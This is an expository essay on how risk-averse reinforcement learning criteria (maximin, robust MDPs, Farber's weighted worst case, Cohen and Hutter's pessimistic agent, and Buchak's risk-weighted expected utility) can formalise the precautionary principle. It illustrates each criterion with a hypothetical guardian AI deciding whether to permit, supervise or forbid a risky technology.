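# Risk-averse reinforcement learning criteria as formal versions of the precautionary principle

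## Precautionary rules and the choices of a guardian AI

The precautionary principle, popularly summarized as "better safe than sorry", is a family of rules for decisions that might cause grave harm when the evidence of that harm is incomplete. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, describes it as the successor of the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* and notes its place in treaties, declarations and legal systems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of what people wanted to avoid repeating. Regulators disregarded the danger because scientific proof was lacking, and by the time the link to lung disease was established, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

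Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program (the agent) learns from numerical rewards how to act. Like regulators, researchers in this field worry that a choice that does well on average may occasionally end in disaster, and they have defined several exact criteria to address this risk. Most of these criteria include a number that sets how much ordinary benefit the agent gives up for safety. The precautionary principle has no such number, so the criteria can serve as candidate readings of it. The choice among them matters most for a guardian AI, a hypothetical system whose task is to protect people or civilisation from catastrophe.

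### The weak and the strong form

The weak form comes from Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out only one reason for delay, so a government that declines to act because a measure costs too much has not broken the rule.

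The strong form dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, scholars, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. They agreed that when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken even if some cause and effect ..." lack full scientific proof (Science and Environmental Health Network, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, 1998). They also placed the burden of proof on the activity's proponent rather than the public. They objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove who harmed them.

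*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the precautionary principle. On the weak version, uncertainty is no reason to omit precautions, while on the strong version it is a reason to take them. The strong version therefore requires serious measures against any serious harm we cannot rule out. Suppose a pesticide might kill bees. Under the weak version, a ministry cannot cite the lack of proof to justify leaving the pesticide on sale. Under the strong version, the ministry must act, and the manufacturer must provide evidence that the pesticide is safe.

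Both texts leave much unspecified. Rio applies to "serious or irreversible" harm but does not define those terms, while Wingspread does not qualify the harm at all, so the stronger rule also has the lower threshold. Neither text sets a probability below which a threat is too remote to count. Rio requires cost-effectiveness but does not specify how to measure it. Wingspread does not mention cost, although it requires decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives, including no action.

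Writing the precautionary principle as a template shows its gaps. In *Navigating Through the Precautionary Principle(s)*, Bravo (2023) finds three elements in much of the literature: a condition on what people know, a condition on how bad the harm is, and a recommended precaution. The economist Alan Randall turns these into variables in a version reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If there is evidence stronger than E that an activity poses a threat more serious than T, we should use a remedy more potent than R. The Rio and Wingspread versions express E, T and R in words that readers can interpret very differently.

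The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a procedure for specifying the harm, the standard of evidence and the precaution in a precautionary rule. He starts with a safety target and defines harm as a failure to meet it. He then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice, meaning that the rule does not also condemn the precaution it recommends. Among the precautions that pass, he takes the cheapest. The consistency test is a reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues in *Precautions & nature* that regulation always creates risks of its own, so the precautionary principle, read literally, bans the measures it demands. Steel's procedure constrains these choices, but it does not supply the safety target, which the result mostly depends on.

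### Doubts about a single rule

Some philosophers think the search for one formula is a mistake. In *There is no core to precaution*, Thalos (2009) argued against Stephen Gardiner, who had proposed a core principle of choosing by the worst case when certain conditions hold. Her counterexamples come from navigation, where navigators take different precautions at different stages, from first meeting a dilemma to resolving it. In her view, these practices can't be ranked as weaker or stronger on a common scale. If she is right, the labels "weak" and "strong" have little meaning.

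Bravo sets out three reasons for Thalos's view, together with Steel's replies. The first is that the "pre" in "precaution" can refer to acting cautiously beforehand, putting some values ahead of others, planning for an uncertain future, or avoiding injustice, and that these meanings do not overlap. Steel answers that early action and planning both follow from the idea of acting before the evidence is overwhelming, and that injustice is a factor in judging how severe a threat is. He excludes ranking values because it is hard to reconcile with proportionate precautions.

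Her next reason is that the timing of precautions varies. A hunter with a firearm takes care before the shot, whereas a farmer can spread precautions over many actions and revise them as new data arrive. Steel replies that the principle fits both patterns, and that revision helps because it allows less burdensome precautions. Thalos also observes that people take precautions even when they have reliable probabilities. Steel accommodates this by defining scientific uncertainty as a lack of predictive ability, which can persist even where probability estimates exist.

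Steel has the stronger argument about timing. Reinforcement learning partly supports him, because its rules of behaviour specify in advance how an agent will respond to whatever it later observes. His treatment of values is less convincing, because he excludes the ranking of values from the principle by stipulation, and some people who invoke precaution mean exactly that safety outranks other goods. Thalos's view is in any case compatible with a more modest use of formal criteria, in which each criterion describes one precautionary practice exactly and none is meant to describe them all.

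Sprenger has a different complaint. He accepts that precaution matters but doubts that it is a decision rule, meaning a rule that turns an assessment of uncertainties and losses into a choice. A simple rule of this type would be to prefer whichever act is less likely to have a fatal outcome. Martin Peterson has proved that such rules conflict with standard axioms of rational choice. Sprenger adds that they are unrealistically conservative, because nobody can rule out in advance that a new drug will have adverse effects, yet the benefits may justify the risk. He also points out that for extreme events, such as runaway climate change, scientists often have no meaningful probabilities to put into the rule.

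Sprenger proposes robustness instead. He calls a decision precautionary if it holds up when the models and estimates behind it change. His example is the Sumatran rhino. In the 1980s, conservation scientists compared captive breeding, translocation and a new reserve by expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). In Sprenger's simplified figures, captive breeding scores 0.159 and each of the other options scores 0.086. Policy makers adopted captive breeding, with disastrous results. The captive population was especially vulnerable to demographic accidents, the most likely of the listed hazards.

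Helen Regan and colleagues later reanalysed the problem with the info-gap method. They asked how wrong the estimates could be before each option fell below an acceptable level of performance. Captive breeding was the better choice only if the estimates were close to the truth, and the new reserve was better if the errors were larger. Sprenger concedes that the method gives little protection when the first estimate is grossly mistaken, because it examines values around that estimate.

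Of these doubts, the one about missing probabilities is the most serious for any criterion that takes a probability of catastrophe as its input. The charge of excessive conservatism applies mainly to rules based only on fatal outcomes, and a criterion with an adjustable number need not be so extreme. There is also a practical reason to continue with decision rules. A committee can adopt a vague principle and settle each case by discussion, but an AI system that maximises an objective cannot, because the objective already ranks the options and so fixes how much benefit a given reduction in risk is worth.

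### Policies, returns and unknown probabilities

Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the model on which the field rests, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has the following parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations the agent may be in;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
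- a reward function R(s, a), the immediate payoff of that action;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards; and
- a horizon H, the number of decisions to be made.

A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state. When the agent follows a policy, it produces a history of states and actions, and the return is the total discounted reward along that history:

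G = R(s₁, a₁) + γR(s₂, a₂) + γ²R(s₃, a₃) + …

Because the transitions involve chance, the same policy can yield a high return on one run and a low return on the next, so each policy has a distribution of returns. The standard criterion ranks policies only by the mean of this distribution. If one policy always returns 50 and another returns 0 or 100 with equal probability, the standard criterion ranks them equally, although a cautious person would prefer the first.

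*R2L* (2025) describes risk-sensitive reinforcement learning as replacing the mean return with a risk measure, a function that takes account of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. According to *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026), the purpose is to encode a preference about risk over the returns that the environment produces.

The model must also represent catastrophe. Geibel and Wysotzki's *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) offers a way to do this with error states, which are bad states in which the agent's control ends. It defines the risk of a policy, from a given starting state, as the probability that an agent following the policy ever enters an error state. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), the damage may be to the agent, the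 learning system or any external entity. For a guardian AI, the external entity is civilisation. This risk is a property of the whole policy, so a policy made up of individually safe-looking steps can still have a high probability of eventually reaching an error state.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are known, which is often untrue. Decision theorists speak of risk when they can list the possible outcomes and assign probabilities to them, as with a roulette wheel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with uncertainty, where the outcomes are known but the probabilities are missing or imprecise, and with ignorance, where even the list of outcomes is incomplete. Ambiguity is the usual name for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The first release of an engineered organism is more likely to involve ambiguity than risk, since the chance of disaster might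 be one in a thousand under one credible model and one in twenty under another.

In an MDP, ambiguity means that several transition functions fit the evidence. A reinforcement learning agent ordinarily deals with an unknown environment by trial and error, which works well where errors are survivable and frequent. Trial and error fails for extinction, because no agent can estimate its probability by counting past cases. A guardian AI would have to rely on models and analogies instead, and Sprenger is most cautious about these kinds of evidence.

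### The survival-weighted objective

A guardian AI would be an AI system whose task is to protect humanity from catastrophe, including catastrophes that humanity's own technology might cause. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed one in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, would have worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, and would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

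Goertzel's goals for this system include a mandate to help abolish disease and scarcity, a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals, and a strong inhibition against actions that a large majority of humans would oppose. These goals will sometimes conflict. For example, a new technology may cure diseases but also carry a small chance of disaster, and the list includes no rule for how much risk the system should accept in exchange for the cures.

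The survival-weighted objective supplies such a rate. For a policy π, it is

J(π) = E[B] − M × P(C)

Here E[B] is the expected benefit under the policy, P(C) is the probability of catastrophe, and M is the survival weight, a penalty in the same units as the benefit. If M is 1,000, each additional percentage point of catastrophe risk lowers the policy's score by 10 units. A designer can build the penalty into an MDP by attaching a reward of −M to every error state. This matches the formula exactly only without discounting, because a discount factor below 1 makes the penalty for a catastrophe in the distant future smaller than the penalty for the same catastrophe tomorrow.

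### Permit, Supervise or Forbid

Suppose a guardian AI must decide whether to Permit a new technology, Supervise its use or Forbid it. Permitting it brings the largest benefit and the largest chance of catastrophe. Supervising it brings less benefit but cuts that chance to a tenth. Forbidding it removes the chance but leaves little benefit. If the catastrophe occurs, the benefit is 0 whatever the AI chose.

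| Option | Benefit without catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 100 | 1% | 99 |
| Supervise | 60 | 0.1% | 59.94 |
| Forbid | 10 | 0% | 10 |

The figures are illustrative. As an MDP, the problem has one decision, and each option leads to either a normal end state or an error state. The expected benefit is 0.99 × 100 = 99 for Permit, 0.999 × 60 = 59.94 for Supervise, and 10 for Forbid. An AI that maximises expected benefit, which is the survival-weighted objective with M set to zero, therefore permits the technology.

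This result depends heavily on assigning a value of 0 after a catastrophe. That makes the end of civilisation only as bad as a technology that turned out to be useless, so the 1% risk reduces the value of Permit by only one unit. On this scale, greater caution sacrifices a lot of expected benefit. Moving from Permit to Supervise gives up 39.06 units and prevents, on average, nine catastrophes in every thousand such decisions. Moving from Supervise to Forbid gives up another 49.94 units and prevents one more.

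Neither classic wording determines the AI's choice. Under Rio, the lack of full scientific proof of danger is not enough reason to permit the technology, but the wording leaves open whether supervision is "cost-effective" when it consumes 40 of 100 units of benefit. Under Wingspread, the AI must take some precaution, which counts against Permit. But Supervise and Forbid are both precautions, and the burden of proof does not decide between them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an activity's proponents must prove its safety to a certain threshold, not with absolute certainty. Wingspread does not give that threshold, so the AI cannot use the statement to judge whether a remaining chance of 0.1% is low enough.

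## The view that the worst case should decide

One answer to the question about the remaining 0.1% is that no chance of catastrophe is low enough to ignore. On this view, an AI should choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Decision theorists call this rule maximin, because it maximises the minimum. To apply it, the AI only has to list the possible outcomes and rank them from worst to best. It does not need their probabilities or any measure of how much worse one outcome is than another.

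The worst outcome of both Permit and Supervise is the catastrophe, which has a benefit of 0. Forbid cannot lead to the catastrophe, and its worst outcome has a benefit of 10, so an AI that follows maximin forbids the technology.

The AI chooses Forbid whenever the chance of catastrophe is above zero, however small it is. Suppose better supervision lowers that chance from one in a thousand to one in a billion. The expected benefit of Supervise rises to almost 60, but its worst outcome is still 0. The AI therefore still chooses Forbid, giving up about 50 units of expected benefit to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. It switches to Supervise only if the chance is exactly zero, because the worst outcome of Supervise is then 60. Making the catastrophe worse doesn't change the choice either, because 0 is already lower than Forbid's 10.

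### Gardiner's conditions

Maximin is absurd as a rule for every choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case with two options and two scenarios, in which the first option yields 7 or 6 and the second yields 15 or 5. An agent that follows maximin takes the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. It would do so even if it knew the better scenario had a probability of 99%.

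Gardiner's conditions, which he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls, confine the rule to cases where:

- knowledge of the likelihoods is impossible, or at best extremely insecure;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

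Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He also thinks the restricted rule fits climate change, where people disagree about whether its conditions hold (for example, about which outcomes are unacceptable) rather than about the rule itself. Jonathan Aldred reads the second condition as the value judgment that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them.

Where all four conditions hold, the argument for maximin is good. If a family has enough to live on, extra money is a poor reason to take a gamble with unknown odds that might leave it destitute. The running example does not meet the conditions, because its probabilities are known and the gap between 10 and 60 is large. Gardiner's argument would support Forbid only if the figures of 1% and 0.1% were little better than guesses and people were content with a benefit of 10. It is hard to accept that people would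 be content with 10 when the technology cures diseases, because patients who need the cure care a great deal about gains above the guaranteed minimum.

### Ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak distinguishes two foundations for worst-case reasoning. One is ambiguity aversion, the idea that if we cannot assign sharp probabilities to the scenarios, we should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, the idea that worse scenarios deserve more attention even when their probabilities are sharp.

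If scientists established beyond doubt that supervised use carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, someone who favoured Forbid out of ambiguity aversion would lose their reason for it, but someone who favoured it out of risk avoidance would not. Gardiner's first condition places him closer to ambiguity aversion. Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle because it correctly identifies the ethical facts that should matter to the principle's supporters. She also shows that either foundation can support a milder view that gives the worst case extra weight without ignoring other outcomes. Conditional value at risk, which averages over a fixed share of the worst outcomes, is one such rule.

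The mathematics of ambiguity aversion is more developed. *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty* (Quiggin, 2004) describes the multiple-priors model of the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler as the most successful approach to ambiguity. In this model, the decision-maker considers a set of probability distributions and evaluates each action by the distribution least favourable to it.

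An example in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle* (Henry and Henry, 2002) shows that this differs from plain maximin. The paper treats scientific knowledge as a set of theories, each with its own probabilities. One theory gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and a windfall a 5% chance, and the other reverses these figures. An investment pays −110 in the catastrophe, −10 in a bad state, +10 in a good state and +110 with the windfall. Its expected payoff is +4 under the first theory and −4 under the second. A hedged alternative pays −20 in the catastrophe or the bad state and +11 in the good state or with the windfall, so its expected payoff is −4.5 under both theories.

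Henry and Henry regard the hedge as the intuitively precautionary act because it removes the ambiguity. Plain maximin also favours the hedge, since its worst loss is 20, compared with 110 for the investment. But a planner who goes by the least favourable theory values the investment at −4 and the hedge at −4.5, and so takes the investment. An AI that guards against the worst theory can therefore still accept a chance of the worst outcome, if every theory in the set gives that outcome a low enough probability.

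### Robust MDPs

Reinforcement learning has versions of both rules. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, trace plain maximin in this field to a 1994 algorithm by Heger, which maximises the worst-case return in a known MDP. They note that Gaskett later found experimentally that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Most later work instead uses a robust MDP to guard against the worst model.

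As *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines it, a robust MDP replaces the single transition function of an ordinary MDP with a set of them, called the uncertainty set. The method then has three steps:

1. The designer puts into the set every transition function that the evidence leaves plausible.
2. For each policy, the agent works out the expected return under each transition function in the set and keeps only the lowest figure.
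3. The agent chooses the policy for which this lowest figure is highest.

We can picture the minimum in the second step as an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the model under which that policy does worst.

Comparing all policies in this way is usually impossible, because there are too many of them. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) cites a proof by Wiesemann and colleagues that finding the best policy is strongly NP-hard for a general uncertainty set, which means that no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. Researchers therefore usually assume that the set is rectangular. In its simplest form, this means that the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately, without regard to the choices made elsewhere. The problem then breaks up into single steps, and the value V(s) of being in state s satisfies the robust Bellman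 equation:

V(s) = maxₐ min_T [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the minimum runs over the transition functions in the set. The bracket contains the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For each action, the adversary chooses the probabilities that make the sum smallest, and the agent then takes the action with the largest minimum. In practice, a program starts from a guess at the values and applies the equation repeatedly. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for a fixed policy, the corresponding update is a contraction with a single fixed point, so each pass brings the estimates closer to the correct values.

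*Robust Markov Decision Process* warns that rectangularity can be very conservative when the probabilities in different states depend on common factors. Suppose scientists know that an engineered organism survives either cold or heat, but not both. A rectangular adversary can still make the organism survive the cold in Norway and the heat in Spain, so the agent prepares for a case that the scientists have ruled out.

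The size of the uncertainty set determines how cautious the agent is. In the running example, suppose the set contains every model in which each option's chance of catastrophe is at most k times its original value. Forbid is worth 10 under every model in the set.

| k | Highest chance of catastrophe (Permit, Supervise) | Lowest expected benefit (Permit, Supervise) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1%, 0.1% | 99, 59.94 | Permit |
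| 10 | 10%, 1% | 90, 59.4 | Permit |
| 50 | 50%, 5% | 50, 57 | Supervise |
| 500 | 100%, 50% | 0, 30 | Supervise |
| 1,000 | 100%, 100% | 0, 0 | Forbid |

The AI switches from Permit to Supervise when k reaches about 43, and from Supervise to Forbid at about 833. In the last row, the AI makes the same choice as under plain maximin, because the set now includes models in which disaster is certain. A robust MDP can therefore range from maximising expected benefit to plain maximin, depending on which models the designer includes.

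This decision can be implicit in an algorithm. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record and cannot experiment, so designers often make it pessimistic about actions the record does not cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) works out which uncertainty sets some of these algorithms imply. For the classic kind that learns without a model of its environment, the set allows for error in the rewards but not in the transitions. A guardian AI of this kind would be cautious about payoffs but not about how one event leads to another.

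### Farber's weighted worst case

The legal scholar Daniel Farber wants to keep the worst case in view without letting it decide alone. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes what he calls the α-precautionary principle. It assigns to a course of action the cost

α × (harm in the worst case) + (1 − α) × (harm in the best case)

Farber's α measures pessimism on a scale from 0 to 1. When α equals 1, only the worst case counts and the rule becomes maximin. This α is unrelated to the tail level, which the same letter denotes elsewhere in the literature.

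Farber applies the formula to climate change. If α is 0.5, the worst case costs a trillion dollars and the best case costs nothing, it is worth spending up to $500 billion to avoid the risk. He then considers a very optimistic decision-maker, with an α of 0.01. The best case is now a trillion-dollar gain from warming, and the worst is the end of civilisation, valued at $1,000 trillion. The weighted cost of doing nothing is 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about $9 trillion, so even this optimist should invest heavily in prevention. For nanotechnology, where the best case is also extreme, Farber thinks the rule would not justify stopping research but would justify restricting uses that expose the public until more is known about the risks.

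The rule has the advantage that officials can understand it. They need to decide which best case and which worst case are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be. Its weakness is that it uses only the two extremes. In the running example, Permit scores 100 × (1 − α), Supervise scores 60 × (1 − α) and Forbid scores 10. The AI permits the technology when α is below 0.9 and forbids it when α is above that. It never chooses Supervise, even though Supervise reduces the risk tenfold, because Supervise has the same worst outcome as Permit and a lower best one.

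The rule works better when applied to models than to outcomes, and Farber's general definition takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected utility across models. With the uncertainty set for k = 50, the expected utility of Permit ranges from 50 to 100 and that of Supervise from 57 to 60, so the AI prefers Supervise once α, the weight on the worst model, exceeds about 0.85. The designer has to choose both α and the size of the set.

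### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter have the agent build the uncertainty set from its own beliefs, whereas in a robust MDP the designer chooses it. Their agent starts with a prior probability for each of a large collection of world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how observations and rewards depend on everything that has happened so far. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. At each step, it ranks the models by their current probability and keeps them from the top down until their total probability exceeds a number β. Cohen and Hutter call a policy's lowest expected return under any of the kept models its pessimistic value, and the agent follows the policy for which this value is highest. They call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic".

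Suppose a guardian AI has four models of the new technology:

- Model A (probability 70%) has the original chances of catastrophe, 1% for Permit and 0.1% for Supervise.
- Model B (20%) puts them at 10% and 1%.
- Model C (7%) puts them at 60% and 6%.
- Model D (3%) makes catastrophe certain under either option.

With β = 0.85, the AI keeps A and B. The lowest expected benefits are 90 for Permit and 59.4 for Supervise, so it permits the technology. With β = 0.95, it also keeps C, which lowers these figures to 40 and 56.4, so it supervises the technology instead. With β = 0.98, it must also keep D, so it forbids the technology.

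Such a pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it may never learn that its pessimism is unfounded. Trial and error doesn't solve this because, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out, any untried action might be disastrous. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, who can choose an action for the agent. To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor according to their current probabilities, then calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever the pessimistic value is zero, which means that, for every policy, at least one kept model predicts no reward.

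The main safety theorem covers any event E that has not yet happened. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause E unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers need not describe E or even have thought of it.

The proof uses a hypothetical model that behaves exactly like the true world until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Until E happens, this model and the true one predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. If β is high enough, the hypothetical model remains among those the agent keeps. Any policy that causes E then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent either prefers a different policy or defers to the mentor.

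The theorem also limits the probability of failure to at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's prior probability. If that prior is 0.1%, a β of 0.99999 keeps the failure probability to 1% or less. A β of 0.95 gives a bound of 50, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. A "95% pessimistic" agent may therefore have no useful guarantee against a complicated catastrophe, whose twin starts with a very small prior.

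Cohen and Hutter also prove that, despite this caution, the agent's policy gets at least as much reward as the mentor's in the long run, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can even outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which yields twice as much reward as the other, the agent learns to favour the better one.

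The results have limits that matter for a guardian AI. They assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and the performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to perform as well as its mentor. The safety theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, because the proof does not depend on E being harmful. The first use of a new vaccine is as unprecedented as the first release of a dangerous organism, and a sufficiently pessimistic AI would leave both to its mentor. Safety then depends on the mentor's judgement about novel technology, which the AI was supposed to help with.

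The agent is also impossible to build as described. A designer can be confident that the agent's models include the true world only if the class of models is enormous, such as every environment that a computer could simulate, and nobody can do Bayesian updating over a class that large. Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is tractable only when the class is very simple, and they offer it as a guide for approximations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) makes the more restrictive assumption that knowledge carries over between similar situations. Its agent asks a mentor for help when a situation is unlike anything it has met. Under standard assumptions, it performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help, even when some errors are irreparable.

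### Contingencies nobody has modelled

Quiggin also starts from what models leave out but arrives at a different rule. His "incompleteness hypothesis" is that every formal model omits some relevant contingencies, that these omissions generally make its estimates too optimistic, and that the error is larger for problems that people understand less well.

His main illustration is the Rasmussen report of 1974, which estimated the risk of nuclear accidents by tracing the chains of events that could cause them. It put the chance of a core meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team had considered the general type of accident that happened at Three Mile Island in 1979, a partial meltdown, but not the chain of problems behind it, which included the operators' mistakes. That same year, the economist William Nordhaus used the aggregate accident record to estimate that there would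 be about 2,000 fatal accidents per million reactor-years, compared with 32 in the earlier safety study. An error that large, roughly sixtyfold, would move the AI in the table above from Permit to Supervise.

Quiggin thinks that maximin, which lets the worst case decide, is clearly justified only in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. He thinks it would suit environmental problems only if nature were a malevolent opponent. He recommends a burden of proof instead, under which a risky innovation would have to do more than come out ahead in the model, just as engineers calculate the best design and then add a safety margin. This favours the status quo only where people understand it better than the innovation. With climate change, Quiggin argues, people understand the consequences of business as usual less well than those of cutting emissions, so the burden falls on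 business as usual.

Quiggin's argument is a serious problem for robust MDPs, because their adversary can choose only among the models that somebody has put in the set. Cohen and Hutter's agent largely avoids this problem by considering almost every possible world, but this also makes it intractable. Any version that a designer could run would have a smaller class of models, and the bias towards optimism he describes could return.

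### Hansson's objections and Hopster's reply

In *The Limits of Precaution*, Hansson (1997) treats maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle and identifies four difficulties with it. One is that precaution must apply to the protective measure as well as to the danger. His example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might fail, or might be unnecessary because the lake would recover anyway. The treatment also harms animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it. Someone following maximin would therefore leave the lake alone.

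A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each outcome with the best that another choice would have achieved in the same circumstances, and it recommends the treatment. Hansson sides with maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. Many people would find it odd to call withholding the treatment precautionary when the treatment might be the only way to save the lake. For a guardian AI, if Forbid also carried any chance of catastrophe, all three options would have the same worst outcome and maximin would rank them equally.

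Hansson also points out that outcomes must be comparable, or nobody can say which is worst. The lake example needed numbers for two quite different harms. A reward function always supplies such numbers, but they may be wrong.

Judging each decision separately by its worst case may also produce a policy that is not cautious overall. A regulator who rejects every new antibiotic because of its worst side effect may leave the population with no treatment for a resistant infection. Using an MDP reduces this problem because the criterion ranks whole policies, but only for decisions that the designer has included in the model.

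Hansson's most damaging point is that maximin depends on which scenarios count as possible, and it is hard to find a principled way to exclude the far-fetched ones. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that every plausible version of the principle already excludes them through what he calls the de minimis requirement. Only realistic threats can justify precaution, however severe the harm would be. Among realistic threats, the worse the harm, the less evidence is needed. Hopster finds no credible scientific basis for the fear that 5G networks damage health, so that threat fails the requirement. He concedes that the boundary may be vague and contested, but he thinks there are clear cases on either side.

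This is a good answer to the charge of paranoia, and Cohen and Hutter's β similarly excludes the least probable models. It is less helpful for an AI system, which needs an exact boundary. Hopster would use cost–benefit analysis where the probabilities are well established and keep precaution for cases where they are less clear. But if a designer combined maximin with a probability threshold in the running example, the choice would depend entirely on the threshold. The AI would forbid the technology if it ignored risks below 0.05%, supervise if it ignored risks below 0.5% (because the worst outcome of Supervise would become 60), and permit the technology if it ignored risks below 2%.

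## The view that bad outcomes should count for more

Even with a probability threshold, maximin gives a catastrophe either all of the weight or none. A more gradual rule counts every outcome but gives the worse ones more weight than their probabilities alone would give them. Buchak proposes such a rule to replace the strong precautionary principle. She argues that it avoids the criticisms that the principle lacks a justification, is too vague to apply and ignores the downsides of precautions.

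### Risk-weighted expected utility

One way to calculate expected utility is to start with the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. If the outcomes, from worst to best, have utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting uᵢ or better, then

EU = u₁ + P₂(u₂ − u₁) + … + Pₙ(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) applies a function r to each of these probabilities:

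REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function r describes a person's attitude to risk. It never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, REU is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as with r(p) = p², an uncertain improvement gets less weight than its probability, so worse outcomes get more weight.

Buchak (2023) gives the example of a trip to the beach in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* The trip has a utility of 2 in cold weather (probability 20%), 3 in warm weather (40%) and 6 in hot weather (40%). Its expected utility is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. With r(p) = p², its value falls to 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12. A person with this attitude would give up the trip for a guaranteed utility of 3.5, but someone who maximises expected utility would not.

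Economists usually explain caution about money by saying that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Buchak's theory also allows caution about utility itself, so two people who agree on every probability and every value can still reasonably choose differently. But she thinks someone who values a career in music ten times as much as one in law, and has a 98% chance of succeeding in music, would be unreasonably cautious to choose law.

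### Buchak on climate policy

Buchak compares an industrious policy, which leaves carbon emissions unrestricted, with a precautionary policy, which limits them. In her illustrative figures, the chance of six degrees of warming is 5% under the industrious policy and 1% under the precautionary one. This warming has a utility of −10,000 for future people. If it does not happen, their utility is 500 under the industrious policy and 0 under the precautionary one.

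For future people, the industrious policy has an expected utility of −25 and the precautionary policy −100, so the industrious policy is better. With r(p) = p^2.5, the figures become about −764 and −248, so the precautionary policy is better. Any exponent above about 1.2 reverses the ranking. Present people, for whom the warming has a utility of −1,000, do better under the industrious policy by either calculation.

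The decision therefore depends on which attitude we attribute to future people, whom nobody can ask. Buchak's "Risk Principle" is that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is a carpool driver who discovers that the back seat belts don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but can make them late by repairing the belts without asking, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk. Future people bear most of the harm from warming, and there are at least as many of them as present people, so Buchak concludes that climate policy should be very cautious.

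Buchak rejects the alternative of assuming that future people have average attitudes, because the attitudes of people alive today are poor evidence about people so distant from us, and because future people have not authorised us to decide on their behalf. She also holds that someone who ends up in the good scenario cannot complain that caution deprived them of a better one, but she admits that she cannot explain this asymmetry and appeals to ordinary practice. The carpool example supports her when the precaution is a minor inconvenience, but a passenger who misses a job interview because of the repair does have a complaint, as would a patient who dies because an AI blocked the technology that would have cured them.

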